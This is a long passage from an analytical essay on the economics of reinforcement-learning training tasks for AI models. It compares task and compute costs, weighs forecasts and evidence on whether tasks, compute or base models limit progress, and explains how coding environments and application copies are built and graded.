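The second calculation is about price. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, ask how much a laboratory spends on running a task once it owns it. An average attempt at a SWE-bench Verified problem ran to about 20,000 tokens, and in their experience the newest training tasks already took about 100,000. They assumed that length would keep growing fivefold a year, which gives 500,000 tokens a year later. For the price of a token they used what xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model, $15 per million output tokens, because a laboratory could sell the same computing time to customers instead. With 64 rollouts per task, one training run costs

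$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

per task. Laboratories reuse tasks across research and production runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400. A laboratory that pays only $100 for the task, they argue, is spoiling an expensive run to save a little money. At the transcript lengths of August 2025, the same sum gives $96 a run and $480 over five uses, which is why they thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than $500. They predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models.

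Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek sampled 16 for that model. The 64 matches the earlier *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues). With 16 rollouts, the cost falls to $120 a run and $600 over five uses. Still, 64 is not an unreasonable assumption. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Xiaomi, used 32 rollouts on coding tasks, and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task can also come up more than once in a run. If R1-Zero really had only 80,000 questions, each came up about four times and received about 67 attempts.

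The price of a rollout is just as uncertain. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a report for the investment-data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimates that a representative office task for an AI agent costs about $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with the $7.50 that Mechanize assumed. The table shows the lifetime computing cost per task over five uses.

| Rollouts per use | At $7.50 a rollout | At $2.56 a rollout |
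|---|---|---|
| 16 | $600 | $205 |
| 32 | $1,200 | $410 |
| 64 | $2,400 | $819 |
| 128 | $4,800 | $1,638 |

These figures are also customer prices, which include a profit margin, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects the average task to cost considerably less to run. The argument does not hold for short problems. DeepSeek spent about $202,000 on the R1-Zero run at rental prices, or between $1 and $2.50 per question, so spending $100 on each question would have been very wasteful. At the other extreme, Import AI (2026) reports that one attempt to rebuild a whole program took 14 hours and cost $251, so 64 such attempts would cost about $16,000.

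Whether costs will rise or fall is also unclear. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, one model needed 43 million tokens to answer about 27% correctly in April 2025, and by December a newer model needed only 5 million. Because the computing cost of any given task falls so quickly, Mechanize's prediction holds only if developers move on to longer tasks at least as fast.

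### Why the conclusion needs complements

Erdil and colleagues assume that tasks and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. They compare a cheap task in an expensive run to cheap tyres on a Ferrari. If tasks and computing power were substitutes, a laboratory could make up for poor tasks with longer runs, and expensive computing wouldn't by itself make expensive tasks worthwhile.

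A standard formula from economics helps to separate what this assumption establishes from what it leaves open. Suppose that a laboratory spends $D$ on making a task and $K$ on running it, and that the benefit is proportional to

$$D^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

for some number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With a fixed total budget, the benefit is greatest when the share $\alpha$ of the money goes on making the task. If $K$ rises fivefold, $D$ should rise fivefold too, exactly as Mechanize predicts. But the right level of $D$ depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a $100 task with $2,400 of computing yields only 39% of what the same $2,500 would yield if split evenly. If $\alpha$ is 0.04, then $100 is the best price to pay. Erdil and colleagues offer no estimate of anything like $\alpha$, so their argument supports rising prices much better than it supports a price of thousands of dollars.

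There is now some direct evidence that task quality matters. Ye and colleagues got better results on all three of their tests when they trained a model on 3,000 carefully filtered coding tasks than when they used about 8,000 tasks that had skipped the cleaning and filtering. More tasks of the same high quality also helped, with scores rising as the set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,545 tasks. These results fit Mechanize's claim that poor tasks waste a training run. They fit less well with the company's prediction that laboratories will abandon automated production in favour of full-time experts who spend months on individual tasks. AI agents wrote and filtered all of the tasks in this study, so a laboratory can improve quality by spending on computing power as well as on salaries.

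Mechanize's two calculations are also in tension. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours. If the average task takes a person eight hours, that is 11 million tasks, which would cost $22 billion at $2,000 each. If the average task takes a month of working time, 550,000 tasks would be enough, at a cost of $1.1 billion, though such long tasks would probably cost more than $2,000 each to build. To reach the first essay's volume affordably, laboratories need either very long tasks or a cheap way to build tasks.

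### Replication training

Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing piece of software and has to write a program that behaves identically. The grader runs both programs and compares their behavior. Training would start with obscure command-line tools for hashing or encryption, then move on to websites, professional software and games.

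Copying existing software is an attractive training task because people have already written an enormous amount of it, just as they had already written the text for pretraining. Each copy can be checked against the original program, whose behaviour determines what is correct. The work also demands skills that models lacked in 2025. To copy an encryption tool of 10,000 lines, a model has to follow long instructions exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes, and keep going for what would be weeks of human work without settling for something that only looks finished.

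Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software, except when moving old software to a new system. They also doubt that replication training would lead to full automation of work. A model could become an excellent coder this way and remain poor at management or at planning outside software. They describe the method as a bridge to some later approach.

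By 2026 other researchers were using replication to test and train models. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with the evaluation organisation METR, models have to rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code. The output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the model never sees. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, that every model failed on the most complex programs, and that a single attempt cost $2,600. The 14-hour attempt at $251 was also on a MirrorCode task, and it succeeded. Epoch AI and METR think a person would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. According to Import AI, the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

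A second benchmark, *ProgramBench* (2026), gives the model a program it can run and the program's documentation, but no source code. Its rules forbid the model to download the source or submit the original program in a thin wrapper, because a copy would pass every comparison with the original. Public software provides many tasks because it is widely available, but this also makes the answers easy to find, so training environments of this kind have to cut off the internet.

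In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built training environments for this kind of work. They got 1,648 environments from 30,459 code repositories, about one for every 18. AI agents compiled each original program and wrote tests of its behaviour, and software then discarded any test that the original failed or that a dummy program could pass. The researchers collected attempts in these environments and trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, to imitate them. Its score on ProgramBench rose from 34.87% to 42.84% of tests passed. However, a better harness, which made the model study the program first and then alternate between writing and reviewing, raised the score to 55.71% without the extra training. Adding the training to that harness raised it only about half a point more, to 56.25%. The result is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the model was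 trained only to imitate attempts.

Ye and colleagues provide a better test. Their agents removed a working feature from a codebase, described what it should do, and built a grader from the behaviour of the original code. The solving model then had to write the feature again. Each task replicates only part of a program. The median original solution was 142 lines, far short of the month-long projects that Mechanize has in mind. The researchers trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO on 5,545 such tasks from 3,185 codebases, and it improved on all five outside benchmarks. On ProgramBench, the share of programs for which it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. On a set of bug repairs called DeepSWE, its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. Practice at rebuilding software therefore helps with other programming work. But all five benchmarks concern software, so the study doesn't test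 the hope of a "GPT-3 moment", in which abilities carry over to entirely new kinds of task.

Automated replication can produce many long tasks. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes 10,159 environments in which a model must rebuild an entire repository, with 2.09 million tests inherited from the original projects, or about 200 per environment. If each environment took a person a month of working hours, the collection would contain about 190 years of continuous human work, and about 50 such collections would reach Mechanize's 10,000 years. The month is a guess, but 10,000 years is no longer absurdly far off, at least within software.

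### What laboratories pay

In January 2026, five months after Mechanize's forecast, Barber and Denain published the prices that their interviewees had seen. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software task could cost $20,000. The usual range therefore reached only the low end of Mechanize's "few thousand dollars", and the typical task cost less. Barber and Denain also quote Mechanize's figure of $2,400 for the computing cost per task, so their article isn't independent support for it.

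Laboratories usually buy in bulk. The founder of one environment company said that contracts often reach seven figures a quarter or more, while a researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. Average prices are therefore hard to interpret, since a $400 task and a $2,000 task might be the same work sold on different terms.

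Environments have their own prices. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, the set would cost several million dollars, and OpenAI can reuse it for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost about $300,000. *The data industry is still immature*, a weaker source consisting of personal notes, mentions reports of more than $1 million for a single environment. These figures are consistent with the lower task prices, since a $1 million environment used for 500 tasks costs $2,000 per task.

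Mechanize's one-year deadline passed in August 2026. Later reports mostly concern whole environments or whole companies, so they can't show whether the price of a typical task had reached a few thousand dollars by then. They do show continued demand from investors. In July, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported that the environment builder had raised money from the venture-capital firms Wing VC and 8VC, and from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that another start-up raised money in October to build simulated workplaces, with Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among the investors.

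Estimates of laboratories' total spending on environments vary more than tenfold. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and projects three- to fivefold growth in 2026, which would still leave it well short of $1 billion. Wing VC invests in environment companies and has reason to talk the market up, so its low estimate is fairly credible. Barber and Denain also give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and even $1 billion is only about 5% of that.

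This gap counts against the idea that laboratories should spend similar amounts on making a task and on running it, but doesn't refute it. Research computing covers pretraining and experiments as well as reinforcement learning. Spending on purchases also excludes the salaries of in-house teams and the tasks that laboratories collect themselves. For instance, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, by Kourabi and Patel's count.

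### Worth buying, or the tightest limit?

If laboratories did spend billions on tasks, that would show that tasks are worth their price, but not that they are the bottleneck, which depends on what the next dollar would add. A sensible buyer divides spending so that the last dollar spent on each input does the same amount of good. Total spending can then differ enormously between inputs without any of them being the bottleneck. For the same reason, laboratories' far higher spending on computing doesn't prove that computing is the tightest limit.

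Prices are also a poor guide to how important tasks are, because they depend on the cost of supply as well as on value. More than 35 companies were selling environments by January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. Kourabi and Patel think that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen of them partly to turn environments into a commodity and push prices down. If that works, tasks could become cheap even if they are still essential.

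It is hard to separate the contribution of tasks to AI progress from that of computing power. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of improvement came from training after pretraining. They attribute this improvement to the increase in computing power used for reinforcement learning. But OpenAI was also buying large volumes of tasks during that period, and if the two inputs are complements, as Mechanize assumes, neither would have achieved much alone.

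Sellers provide better evidence of scarcity. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. If that is typical, laboratories want more good tasks at current prices than sellers can supply, and extra money can't quickly buy them. But computing power can be short in the same way when chips or electricity run out. A laboratory could compare the two directly by running two otherwise identical projects, moving some money from computing to tasks in one of them, and seeing which produced the better model.

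## The view that compute, base models and algorithms still set the pace

Without results from such an experiment, people who doubt that tasks are the main limit tend to argue from the overall pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt did so in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He was responding to a popular hope that laboratories had so far scaled up reinforcement learning with poor tasks, and that AI would improve much faster than usual once they had good ones.

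### Greenblatt's case that better tasks are part of the trend

Greenblatt replied that laboratories had been getting better tasks all along. He thought these had driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already included their effect. In his account, a steady trend in AI is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks trend-breaking to the people working on it. Progress would slow if these advances stopped, so better tasks help maintain its usual rate.

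He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that broke the trend: deep learning at scale, and possibly scaling up text pretraining. A similar breakthrough in making tasks could happen, but he saw no particular reason to expect one soon.

Greenblatt doubted that putting more effort into tasks would make progress jump, even if laboratories had only just begun to take them seriously. The extra effort would have to come out of other work that was nearly as useful. A jump would require tasks to be far more useful than the work they displaced, and he saw little public evidence of that. His argument assumes that laboratories were already dividing their effort fairly sensibly. He was also unconvinced by the idea that laboratories were botching their training runs and would soon stop. He estimated that even a fourfold gain in effective computing power is worth only about half a year of ordinary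 progress.

Greenblatt still expected better tasks to drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, though probably not the largest part. He wrote that a twentieth of a laboratory's budget could easily come to $1 billion, which would buy 10 million tasks at $100 each (about an hour of a software engineer's time), a million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. That sum fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. He put their 2025 spending at about $30 billion and $6 billion respectively, and a twentieth of Anthropic's would be $300 million.

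He also thought it reasonable to spend within a factor of ten as much on making a task as on the compute to train on it. He estimated that compute would cost $10 to $1,000 per task, for 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's estimate is higher mainly because it assumes $7.50 a rollout. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay thought the range was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, since 100 training steps of 100 rollouts each make 10,000 rollouts. But a run normally spreads its rollouts over many tasks, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero made only 25 to 67 attempts per question.

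Greenblatt and Mechanize both think that labs should spend heavily on tasks, but they disagree about whether this spending would speed up progress or only keep it going.

### His forecast against measured time horizons

One test is METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by timing people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Greenblatt wrote that if the trend in time horizons continued, AI systems would within three years complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

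His baseline comes from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, posted in August 2025. Time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but the doubling time was closer to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had earlier thought that a rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by that August, and it had not. With a doubling time of $d$ days, horizons grow over a year by a factor of

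$$2^{365/d}$$

which is 3.3 at the historical rate and 6.5 at the 2025 rate. METR then revised its estimates. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revision, horizons were doubling about every three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold a year.

The difference shifts the forecast by about a year and a half. Episode 47 of AXRP (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, mentions a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 5.1 doublings longer. At one doubling every seven months, models would reach that horizon in late 2028, very close to Greenblatt's date. At one every three and a half months, they would reach it around May 2027.

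Progress has therefore been much faster than the long-term trend, and somewhat faster than the quicker pace Greenblatt had already noticed. That pace doesn't seem to have changed sharply since. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

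A known flaw of the measure is that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026) found this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But this can't explain the fast growth of 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

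### Rival causes of the speed-up

Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show that better tasks had caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. During the same period, laboratories did more reinforcement learning, had models write long chains of reasoning, and spent more computing power on each answer. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, models improved most at what they had practised. But the tight limits also stop a model from using much extra computing power, which could equally explain the result.

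The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out, in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that each laboratory sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. That would mean that reinforcement learning caused the speedups, but such training needs tasks, graders and computing power all at once.

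METR estimates that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it historically did, and guesses that AI systems helping with the research account for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the speed-up to reinforcement learning having made progress easier. None of these accounts separates the contribution of better tasks from that of other factors.

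METR found models weaker at judgment than at coding. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In coding and mathematics, by contrast, developers can train models on enormous numbers of automatically graded tasks. We would expect this gap between judgment and coding if the supply of gradable tasks limited progress, although judgment might also just be harder to learn.

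### Ord's information argument

Toby Ord, of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, has a different reason to doubt how far reinforcement learning can go. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much a model can learn per token in the two main stages of training.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text and then receives the correct one. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits of information, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A model that has already learned a lot about language can predict most tokens fairly well, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

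In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, the model has to produce a whole rollout before it gets any feedback at all. If its pass rate on the task is $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.81 at 25% and only 0.14 at 2%. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for a rollout in the first reasoning models, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest software tasks that models could manage in 2025, he guesses a million tokens. He concludes that reinforcement learning offers between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per unit of computing power as pretraining does.

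Growing rollouts make scaling harder still. Suppose that rollout length rises as $n^k$, where $n$ is the number of training steps so far. The total computing work then rises as

$$C \propto n^{k+1}$$

If rollout length grows in direct proportion to the number of steps ($k = 1$), 100 times the computing power allows only 10 times as many steps. If ability also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in computing power adds half as much ability as it would if rollout length were fixed.

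Ord himself raises several objections to the information argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A grader could provide more than one bit by giving partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. The bits also differ in value, because it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded but hardly ever useful to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

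R1-Zero suggests that this last objection is very strong, since the number of bits seems to be a poor guide to how much a model improves. Its 5.3 million attempts, each marked right or wrong, carried at most 5.3 million bits about correctness (about 0.7 megabytes), yet training on them raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 about fivefold.

Ord himself thinks such successes occur because reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth. Like Ngo, he cites game-playing systems that mastered only one game. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, so he expects unplanned abilities to become rarer as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. If he is right, developers will need separate tasks for every area they care about, which would worsen the shortage of tasks. His argument supports pretraining as a source of breadth but doesn't show that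 tasks matter less.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

R1-Zero's improvement is less surprising if the base model could already solve most of those problems in some attempts. Yue and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2025. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on the first try (pass@1), but fewer when both had many tries (pass@k for a large k).

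Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a base model with a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems has a pass@1 of 10%, but given 1,024 tries at each, it will almost certainly solve all of them. If training makes it solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, its pass@1 rises to 60% and its pass@1024 falls to 60%.

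Others reported that longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve, and Sun and colleagues found the same with the right training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried to reconcile this with Yue and colleagues' finding. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. They also trained a second copy of the Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had described, in which pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell.

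The opposite happened where the base model had hardly ever succeeded. On BoxNet, a planning task, training the Qwen model on mathematics raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 tries. The choice of training tasks mattered too. On a set of programming-contest problems, training only on mathematics and training on both mathematics and code changed the Qwen model's success rate with 1,024 tries in opposite directions.

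Cheng and colleagues also compared how the Qwen model solved problems before and after training on mathematics. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from both versions and grouped the answers by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. That doesn't prove the model gained a new ability, because a strategy the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 72% of the time.

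Their mathematical model shows how training could have both effects. It assumes that a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. In an idealised limit, reinforcement learning keeps only the set of strategies $S$ that the training problems favour most, and scales up their old probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z) = \frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(S)} \quad \text{for } z \in S$$

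Here $\pi_0(z)$ is how often the base model picks strategy $z$. Suppose it uses three strategies 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and training favours the second and third, so that their shares rise to 90% and 10% and the first disappears. If only the third strategy can solve a problem, the model now solves it on 10% of tries instead of 1%, and its chance of solving it within 16 tries rises from 15% to 81%. However, the model can no longer solve problems that need the first strategy.

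A model can therefore solve more problems within a fixed number of tries without learning any new strategy. Cheng and colleagues don't prove that reinforcement learning never adds a strategy, because they assume a fixed list of them. For most practical purposes, whether training adds strategies or only strengthens existing ones matters less than it seems, since a user gains a lot when a model goes from succeeding once in a hundred attempts to succeeding most of the time. It matters more for whether training tasks are the bottleneck. If training can only strengthen existing strategies, a task that needs a skill the base model entirely lacks is useless however well designed it is, and the only remedy is a better base model.

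### Pretraining speeds up in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that base models matter most. He writes that other methods mostly "harness" the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of data. He published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's codebase that the models had not trained on.

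As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), this loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, and $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond to probabilities of 37% and 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to 47%.

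In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Much of the earlier fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

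The size of the change is uncertain. OpenAI admits that the test data is small, Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. The cause may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the steep fall is OpenAI catching up, and the fall should level off.

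### What falling loss implies for tasks

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own figures. The comparison also includes scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives these values for OpenAI's models:

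| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's early models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Base models therefore weren't setting the pace at either company in those periods, though the figures don't show whether the gains came from tasks, computing power or better methods.

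Better base models do help. Anthropic put Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 through later training in the same batch, so they probably trained on similar tasks. Fable 5.2 had the lower loss (0.237 against 0.243) and scored two points higher. The gap is small, but this is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in OpenAI's data.

According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration in the capability index to match the sevenfold faster fall in loss. As a rough comparison from the table, GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o from a fall of 0.028 in loss. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, but the index rose by only 27, even with further reinforcement learning. Each further reduction in loss may bring less benefit, or laboratories may have lacked the tasks to make full use of the better base models, and the data fit both explanations.

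The acceleration still counts against the view that tasks have been the main limit throughout. OpenAI found a great deal of room for improvement in pretraining in 2026, which suggests that work on base models was worth more than the flat years before had implied. The main limit on progress could easily have changed during the year.

Computing power may also limit progress less directly than the size of the largest training runs suggests. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says the company trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Mechanize's estimate of 10,000 years of tasks assumed a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so matching one of these smaller runs would take less than 2,000 years of tasks. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains, but thinks computing power may still be the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement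 learning all use so much of it.

The line between algorithms and data is also blurred in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the ratio could be quite different at full scale. If the ratio holds, much of what looks like progress in base models is progress in choosing training data, which Ngo would count as a better environment.

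Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining would lead laboratories to combine smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. If so, pretraining and reinforcement learning would be partial substitutes, and a laboratory short of good tasks could partly compensate with a better base model. But a better base model also makes more of the existing tasks too easy to be useful, so laboratories have to replace tasks sooner when pretraining improves faster.

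## How environments and tasks are built and checked

How fast laboratories can replace tasks that are no longer useful depends on how developers make new ones. Developers can turn old bug fixes from code repositories into tasks, build copies of applications such as an online shop or an email program, or pay professionals to write assignments based on their own work. Laboratories keep most of their methods private, so the best evidence comes from public training sets and from benchmarks, which researchers build in much the same way.

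### Bugs mined from code repositories

Golubev and colleagues took their tasks from SWE-rebench, a public collection of bugs that developers had already fixed. Developers usually submit a bug fix as a pull request, a set of changes for the project's maintainers to review. If the pull request links to a bug report and includes new tests, it supplies the same parts as the DeepChem task: an instruction, a starting commit, a grader and a reference fix.

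The old code then has to run. Builders install the library versions it needs in a container and run the tests twice, once on the buggy code and once with the developers' fix. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, applied these rules to the results:

| Test on the buggy code | Same test with the fix | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The model must make this test pass |
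| Passes | Passes | The model must not break this test |
| Fails | Fails | Builders reject the task |
| Passes | Fails | Builders reject the task |

Every task needs at least one "fail-to-pass" test, the kind in the top row, because otherwise nothing detects the bug.

Setting up environments by hand is slow. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how they built SWE-Gym, an early training set. They extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 Python repositories but set up working environments for only 11 of them. That took about 200 hours of human work and produced 2,438 tasks, or roughly five minutes per task. Almost a third of the tasks came from the data-analysis library pandas.

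Badertdinov and colleagues replaced the manual setup with a language model that reads a project's documentation and writes an installation recipe. They began with about 450,000 pull requests, kept 153,400 as candidates and ended up with 21,336 tasks. The model found a working recipe for only 31% of the repositories. A follow-up by Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, covered 20 programming languages and counted the losses at each stage:

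| Requirement | Pull requests left | Share kept at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | – |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Links to a bug report | 805,598 | 9% |
| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 | 72% |
| Runs, with a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% |
| Has a clear bug report | 33,049 | 80% |
| Gives the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Most were unsuitable, and 93% of the 583,809 suitable ones failed when the builders tried to run them. An AI agent had one try at installing each repository and succeeded about a fifth of the time. In a separate trial on 103 tasks with known working setups, the best agent succeeded on 27% on the first try and 63% within ten tries. Each try cost about nine cents in model fees, so developers could probably recover many of the lost tasks cheaply by retrying.

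The tasks that remain after filtering are not a representative sample of programming work. Each has to fit in one container, which excludes systems that need several services or an external database. In compiled languages, new tests often call functions that only the fix introduces, so they can't compile before the fix is applied. *Robo-SWE* (2026), a collection of bugs in robot software, excluded 96 candidate tasks for this reason.

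A task that works for its builders may also fail on other machines. Fu, Wu and colleagues (*daVinci-Env*, 2026) had to drop about 12% of the tasks in the original SWE-rebench because the reference fix no longer worked on their own machines.

### Copies of applications

Office software and websites don't come with tests for each job a user might do, so builders need another way to tell whether the model succeeded. They also need to control the data, but real websites require logins, limit how often a visitor can act, and can't be reset after each attempt. For *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore had AI agents build 94 imitation web applications whose data a program can load, read and reset.

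Suppose a task is to reorder last month's printer paper and send it to a new office. Before each attempt, a setup program restores the shop's database to a fixed set of starting data, called the seed. It then adds last month's order, opens the shop and checks that everything is in place. The model clicks and types to make the purchase. The grader then checks the database for exactly one new order with the right paper and address. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, follows this procedure, and its graders read the stored records instead of judging from the final screen.

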